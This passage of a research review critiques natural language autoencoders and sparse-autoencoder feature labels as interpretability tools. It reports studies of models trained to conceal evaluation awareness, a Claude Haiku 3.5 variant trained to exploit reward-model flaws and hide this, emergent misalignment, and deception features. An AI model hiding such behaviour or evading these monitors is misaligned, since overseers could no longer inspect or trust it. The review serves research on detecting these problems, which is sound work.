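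Editing descriptions and steering with the result would expose a code in which "cooking" meant football and "tax" meant cooking. If a researcher changed "cooking" to "tax" in the description of a football text, the rebuilt vector would move from football to cooking, and steering with the difference between the two vectors would push the model towards cooking instead of tax. In the real experiment, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" steered the model towards mice, so those words had roughly their ordinary meaning for the reconstructor.

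Now suppose the pair names subjects correctly but adds a reason, as in "football, which the model is using to impress the reader". The reconstructor needs only the word "football", so the FVE is 1 whether the reason is true, false or missing. Checking the description against the text can't show whether the reason is true, because the text doesn't record why the model did anything. Steering can't show this either, because editing the reason doesn't change the rebuilt vector and so leaves no difference to steer with. This version of the objection is much harder to answer, and it applies to claims about the model's reasons, which are the claims people most want from an NLA.

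Training somewhat discourages useless additions, because descriptions have a limited length. The MATS post tested this by adding "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the warm start. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, then dropped it within the first 12% of the second stage. But a false reason that varies with the text can help the reconstructor, so it may survive.

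### How far the checks answer the objection

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and found that deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that all of these claims were about the input text, not what the model was doing with it. Deleting a false claim related to the text also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, as one would expect if the reconstruction depends on how close the description is to the text's subject.

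The steering experiments are a better answer to the objection because they test what the model does. Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a causal link between the edited state and the output. But they point out that this evidence comes from the steering, not from the reconstruction score, and that the state might represent the instructions instead of a belief about rewards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also treat descriptions as hypotheses to confirm by other means, so the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The objection applies fully to descriptions that nobody has checked in this way.

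Evaluation awareness is the hardest case because a state that tracked how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would probably respond to all three manipulations as a belief about being tested would. Some of the examples that counted as aware support this reading. One read only "Consistent with swebench task format". SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks, and recognizing its format need not involve any thought of being tested. The evidence supports the claim that the model represents something that differs between tests and ordinary use, but not the stronger claim that it suspects it is being tested.

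Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognizes an evaluation, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. The sign makes the right answer easier to observe. They tried to predict the sign from earlier activations with linear probes, with a method that translates activations into likely words, and with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about an activation vector. None of these methods predicted it reliably. The researchers did not test NLAs, but their model would allow a more direct test than the three manipulations.

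### False descriptions that reconstruct well

Another experiment in the MATS post is a real counterpart to the code-word example. Claude wrote false summaries for the warm start of an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The table compares this NLA with an ordinary one for the same model. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether their claims fit the text.

| Warm start | FVE after training | Claims that fit the text, before second stage | After |
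|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstruct activations almost equally well, although nearly all of the second one's descriptions are false. Even in the ordinary NLA, the claims became less accurate as the reconstruction improved. False descriptions probably reconstruct well partly because Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even in its false summaries. An NLA trained only on the part about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. The model was small and its NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models.

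In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed specific claims one at a time in descriptions from a released NLA for the same model. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because the test also missed many claims about things the activations were known to contain. In artificial data with known content, all five NLAs developed a private code, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of the false wording but still responded to true claims.

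Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for private codes in one released NLA and didn't find any, since rewording a description barely changed the vector it produced. The study also comes close to testing the objection directly. In all 320 comparisons, an activation was reconstructed better from its own description than from another activation's. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the original did better only 60.2% of the time, which is compatible with guessing given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The study assumed the original descriptions were true, so some of them may have contained errors too.

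In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) substantially raised the share of accurate claims in descriptions by adding a short final stage of training that used a language model to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. When they used these rewards throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that more training on reconstruction kept improving the reconstructions but made the descriptions worse at revealing some things, such as when a book was written.

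### Does a description add anything to the text?

A verbalizer could produce a sensible description by inferring what the text said and commenting on it, which anyone with the text could do without looking inside the model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two older verbalizers, LIT and Patchscopes, on questions such as which currency a country uses. On Llama 3.1 8B, LIT was right 64% of the time and Patchscopes 38%. The same language model, given only the text, was also right 64% of the time.

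Li and colleagues then trained a model on facts about invented people with invented attributes. Neither verbalizer recovered any of these facts from the model's activations. They also did the reverse, training the verbalizers on these facts but not the model. The verbalizers still gave answers that matched the facts 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the question. Some of these answers could be lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers, but the verbalizers seem to have drawn partly on what they learned in their own training.

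Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. The model had learned about the flaws from documents on a fictitious Oxford study. An automated auditor with an NLA could find the cause of the behavior without seeing the training data, while one with an SAE could not do so reliably. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study even when the prompt was a general question. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it inherited what that model had learned about the study. The result shows that an NLA can reveal what a model has learned, which is what an auditor needs, but it is weaker evidence that the activations contained the study's name when the model processed the prompt.

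Tests with secret words avoid this problem. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes 12 models trained to hint at a word such as "moon" without saying it. NLAs made for the original models, which had never encountered the secret, named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. Some of these could be guesses based on the hints. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues applied NLAs to the difference between the altered and original models' activations. Subtracting the activations should cancel much of what both models take from the text. This method recovered the word for most of the models.

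Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions can also help with ordinary text. They asked Qwen3-8B for a blogger's age group, a book's period or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read a few NLA descriptions than when it read the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger model could find the information there. But the descriptions suggest that Qwen's activations held more information about the writer than its answers did.

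Descriptions have been much less useful for explaining why a model did something. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from real conversations and tested which changes to the prompt would alter them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a function in 26 of 30 attempts when its parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of such changes no better with NLAs, activation oracles or labelled SAE features than with the transcript alone. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they rarely gave any reason for the behaviour, even a false one. They stated that the relevant part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

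### Using descriptions to label features

NLA descriptions can also be used to write ordinary feature labels. In June 2026, the forum post *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* reported a trial on 40 SAE features of Gemma-3-27B. For each feature, an NLA described the model's activations at the peak of each of the five top-activating examples, and a language model wrote a label from the five descriptions. The labels scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing.

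Labels written in the usual way from the same five examples also scored close to chance. Such labels have done clearly better in other studies, so this test may be at fault. It used each feature's sixth to fifteenth strongest examples, which often had little in common with the first five. One feature's top three passages were about selling on the website Redbubble, while its seventh was about a software fix and its eighth about an Indian bandit. The experiment therefore can't show whether NLA descriptions make good labels. One reason to expect difficulty is that an NLA describes everything in an activation vector, while a label has to single out what one feature contributes.

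## Research findings that depended on a label

Researchers have used labelled features to draw conclusions about how models reason, whether they are honest about themselves, and why some training makes them behave badly. These conclusions depend on the labels being right, and in each case another label would explain much of the same data.

### Features for "reasoning"

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for the features behind this reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. They noticed that these models often use words like "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively", and hypothesised that such words mark when a model is reasoning.

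To choose the words, they compared how often each one occurs in chains of thought and in ordinary worked solutions to the same problems. They dropped words that are common in books and picked ten of the rest by hand. They then scored each of an SAE's 65,536 features:

score = (share of activity near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share of activity elsewhere)

A feature's share is its average activation divided by the sum of all features' averages. A token is "near" one of the words if it falls between two tokens before the word and three tokens after it. H ranges from 0, for a feature that responds to only one of the ten words, to 1, for a feature that responds to all ten equally.

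The researchers read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and looked at which tokens each feature makes more likely. They judged that 46 of the features represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

They tested these labels by steering. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the model solved 16 (53.3%) without steering and 20 (66.7%) with the most helpful feature strengthened. Most of the other features they reported added one or two problems. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the best result was 95.4%, up from 93.2% without steering. The researchers had chosen nine of the ten features for this experiment because those features improved accuracy on MATH-500, so some of that gain could be due to the selection. They compared steering only with no steering, not with steering other features by the same amount.

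One feature lengthened the chains of thought by 14% to 21%, depending on the test. The feature with the largest gain on AIME made them slightly shorter, so longer thinking can't explain that gain.

Galichin and colleagues also asked whether the features come from training a model to reason. They trained an SAE on an ordinary Llama model, then continued training the SAE in stages, switching to the reasoning model, to reasoning text, or to both. None of the 46 features had a close counterpart in the first SAE or after the switch to the reasoning model alone. After the switch to reasoning text alone, 4% had one, and after both switches 51% to 60% did. But the 46 features came from an SAE trained on the reasoning model with reasoning text, so features of any kind should match best under those conditions. Measuring the same percentages for features unrelated to reasoning would show how much of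 the pattern is specific to reasoning.

The features could instead be labeled "words such as 'wait' and 'but', and the text around them". This label fits the way the researchers found the features. It may also fit the steering results, because a feature that makes a model write "wait" more often could make it check its work more often, even if the feature doesn't represent reflection.

### Inserting a few words

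Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this rival explanation in six models. They included the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained, but chose features from it differently, taking the 100 whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. Their results therefore don't apply directly to the 46.

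For each feature, they found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most, and inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning. They measured the change as

d = (average activation after − average activation before) / standard deviation

These are the results for the SAE from Galichin and colleagues, with candidates chosen using two collections of reasoning text:

| Reasoning text | Large effect (d ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | Small (0.2 to 0.5) | Negligible |
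|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| General questions | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |

In the main experiments, 45% to 90% of the features showed at least a small effect. That range may overstate how much the features depend on single words, because it includes small effects and because the researchers classified each feature by the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. The measure also compares a feature only with its own activity on ordinary text, so a feature with a large effect could still be far more active on real reasoning.

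Ma and colleagues then examined 248 features on which the inserted words had a negligible effect. Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature responded to and looked for two kinds of counterexample to the feature's link with reasoning. The first was text without reasoning that activated the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest reasoning example did. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning example that activated the feature less than 5% as strongly as the strongest example did. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

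None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of "We are given".

The paraphrases are stronger evidence than the counterexamples. If a feature nearly stops activating when the wording changes but the argument stays the same, it isn't tracking the argument. The counterexamples are weaker evidence because Gemini both wrote them and made the final judgement, and because many useful labels would probably fail ten rounds of deliberate searching for exceptions. Running the same procedure on a feature with a well-supported label, such as "Arabic script", would show how strict the procedure is.

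Ma and colleagues' own steering experiment adds little evidence. Strengthening three features of a Gemma model lowered its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard multiple-choice science questions, from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. They describe the changes as minimal or harmful, but 13.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steering may have been strong enough to stop the model from giving usable answers.

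They also offer a reason why an SAE might find the words instead of the reasoning. Suppose a model's activations on reasoning text contain one fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", plus a part that differs with every argument and is spread over many directions. If all these directions are perpendicular, an SAE that penalises total activation with strength λ turns a true value x into

max(|x| − λ/2, 0)

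with the sign of x restored. Suppose the cue has size 1, the varying part also has a total size of about 1 but is spread over 100 directions, and λ/2 is 0.2. The cue survives at 0.8. A typical value in each of the other directions is only 0.1, so the SAE sets about 95% of them to zero and keeps roughly 1% of the varying part's squared size. (These numbers are invented.) The argument assumes from the start that reasoning is spread over many directions, so it shows how an SAE could miss reasoning, not that it does.

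Ma and colleagues accept that a feature could respond to both a cue and the reasoning around it, or that many features could represent reasoning together. Galichin and colleagues' findings that don't rely on the labels are still of interest. They found that some features are active around certain words, and that strengthening these features can change the length of a model's reasoning and sometimes how well it performs.

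### Features for "deception"

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, studied when models claim to have experiences. Their main prompt told a model to focus on its own act of focusing, without mentioning consciousness. Seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models then reported a subjective experience in 66% to 100% of trials. Six of the seven almost never did so after control prompts, such as a request to write about the Roman Empire. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, also reported experiences after some of the control prompts.

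To test whether such claims were only role-play, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE available through Goodfire. They selected features with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After the self-focus prompt, they steered two to four of these features at once and asked the model whether it was conscious. The model's answer was yes in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed the features and in 16% of 50 trials when they amplified them.

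Berg and colleagues argue that if the claims were role-play, amplifying role-play should have produced more of them. They write that the result, taken at face value, implies that models may be role-playing their denials.

This argument works only if the features control whether the model itself is deceiving or playing a part. A label such as "acts of deception" could accurately describe the text that activates a feature even if the feature represents only the topic of deception and does not control whether the model deceives.

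The researchers ran three kinds of control:

| Control | Features suppressed | Features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of experience after the three other prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | 44% | 20% |
| Violent content, rated 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toxic content, rated 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Political bias, rated 1 to 5 | 1.35 | 1.90 |

After the other prompts, the model never claimed an experience, even when the role-play features were suppressed. Suppressing the features therefore isn't enough to make the model claim experiences, and it is harder to argue that its usual denials are role-play. Berg and colleagues could reply that the self-focus prompt creates the state the model reports, so there was nothing to report without it. But then the denials after the other prompts would be honest.

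TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Its results are the best support for the labels, because the questions have nothing to do with consciousness and the model scored higher with the features suppressed than with them amplified in 28 of 29 categories. But this comparison can't show that suppression makes the model more truthful than it is without steering, because amplification may have made it less truthful. Amplifying a feature for fiction or popular myths could also lower the score without any deception by the model.

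Developers train many models to deny being conscious, and suppressing the features might weaken the effects of that training. The ratings of violent, toxic and political content address this possibility. If suppression weakened the effects of training in general, one might expect more violent or toxic text as well, and there was no increase. However, the test doesn't show that steering of this strength could have produced such text, and a model may store its training about consciousness separately from its other training. Berg and colleagues accept that they can't rule out some interference with the training about consciousness.

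The consciousness experiment has no reported comparison with randomly chosen features. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) includes one in its steering experiments. For each group of features labelled as related to deception, the researchers draw random groups of the same size that exclude those features, steer them in the same way, and check whether the original group's effect stands out from theirs. In the consciousness experiment, such a test would show whether the answers depend on the features that were steered or change with almost any disturbance of this size.

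### Lying, or talk of illusion

The model's answers suggest that the features may instead represent the topic of fakery. With the features amplified, the model called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" in one answer and called its words "a fabrication of awareness" in another. Both answers are denials, but they are also about pretence. If the features represent fakery, amplifying them would push that topic into the answer, and the obvious way to combine fakery with consciousness is to say that the consciousness is fake. Suppressing them would remove the topic, and the self-focus prompt would then produce a yes. This account predicts the main result without assuming that the denial or the yes is honest.

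To test whether a feature represents the act of deceiving or the topic of lying, researchers could have the model state things it represents as false in text that never mentions lying, then have it discuss lying honestly. A feature for the act should be active in the first case, and a feature for the topic in the second.

In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) studied the question without using these features. They asked models from three families more than a hundred questions about consciousness and experience. The models consistently denied being sentient, and classifiers trained to detect their underlying beliefs gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. A comment on the forum post *claude and performative uncertainty* quotes Kaiser and Enderby's explanation for the conflict with Berg and colleagues, which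 is that steering these features "may be moving models to a different belief state". On that view, steering changes what a model represents as true about itself rather than whether it reports this honestly.

The comment lists other possible reasons, including differences between the models and errors in either tool. The label on a belief classifier also has to be correct. If the classifier instead responds to how true sentences usually sound, it could classify a trained denial as sincere.

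Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced models' statements about themselves through their training data. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the huge collections of text used at first, but common in the small set of example conversations used later. Further training on people's preferences then suppressed claims to be conscious. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better as evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the details may differ in one the size of Llama 3.3 70B, but the conclusion applies wherever training selects the answer. Making a model switch between trained answers therefore doesn't show which is true.

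Berg and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model might describe experiences by drawing on what people have written about theirs, without representing this as role-play. Role-play features would then stay inactive even though the description was an imitation.

### The "toxic persona" feature

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They compared SAE features before and after such training and found one that they called "toxic persona". They chose the name because the text that activated the feature most included quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the feature made an ordinary model behave badly, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. They also used its activity to detect misalignment.

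Much of this would survive if the feature had only a number:

| Result or conclusion | Does it need the name? |
|---|---|
| Strengthening the feature makes an ordinary model misbehave | No |
| Suppressing it improves a misaligned model | No |
| Its activity distinguishes the misaligned models tested from ordinary ones | No |
| It will also detect other kinds of misalignment | Partly |
| Models misbehave because they have taken on a bad character | Yes |

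The last conclusion is the most interesting because it would explain how lessons about code could affect advice on health or money. But labels such as "hostile or contemptuous language" or "things that villains say" would fit similar top-activating examples. Steering in both directions is good evidence that the feature influences behaviour, but it doesn't show which label is correct, because we would expect the same effects if one of these other labels were right.

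Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, illustrate this problem with a model that must choose a gender for the doctor when translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. In their invented training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, so a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could be labeled "doctor" or "male". The label "doctor" implies that the model infers gender from profession, which would be a bias, while "male" does not. Both labels fit the training data equally well, so researchers need cases where only one applies, such as a female doctor, to determine which is right.

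For the persona feature, such cases would include a villain who speaks politely and a decent person who swears. A persona feature should respond more to the villain, while a feature for hostile language should respond more to the swearing. The difference also matters for detection, because a model that gives harmful advice in a friendly tone might not activate a feature that tracks hostile language. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier feature for refusing requests that was found using text in chat format and did not carry over to web text. A detector can be accurate on every model tested so far and still fail when the text or the kind of misbehaviour changes.

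### Predicting, steering and mediating

These disputes are easier to follow with a distinction from *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026). A feature may predict sentiment, help steer it, or mediate the model's own decision about it, meaning that the model relies on the feature when nobody intervenes. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

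A feature's name doesn't affect how accurately it predicts, but testing that accuracy requires new data and a fair comparison. If the aim is to detect misalignment, researchers should compare the feature with a classifier trained directly on the model's activations, using the same examples.

Steering needs a check for side effects and a comparison with simpler methods. In one test of controlling a model's output language, the survey reports scores of 42.3 for steering with SAE features and 84.5 for steering with a direction computed directly from the activations. The two methods also used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

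Steering can also change more than the feature. An SAE rebuilds activations **h** imperfectly and leaves an error **e**. If a researcher edits the feature values from **z** to **z′** and gives the model the newly rebuilt activations, the edit also removes **e**, which may alter the output by itself. With the features' directions as the columns of **D**, the survey recommends

**h′** = **h** + **D**(**z′** − **z**)

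which changes the chosen features and leaves the error in place.

The claim that a feature is **mediating** a behavior is the hardest to support. An intervention can work through a route the model doesn't normally use, and unnatural activations make this more likely. Galichin and colleagues steered by adding twice a feature's highest recorded activation. An improvement at that strength is evidence of control, but weak evidence that the feature has the same effect at its usual strength. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend setting features to values that occur naturally, comparing the results with those of other edits of the same size, and checking whether the model could reach its answer by another path.

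To test the persona feature, researchers could run the original and misaligned models on the same question, then set the feature in the misaligned model to its value in the original. If this removed the bad behaviour and similar changes to other features did not, that would be good evidence that the feature mediates the behaviour. Supporting the feature's name would also require showing that it responds to the polite villain.
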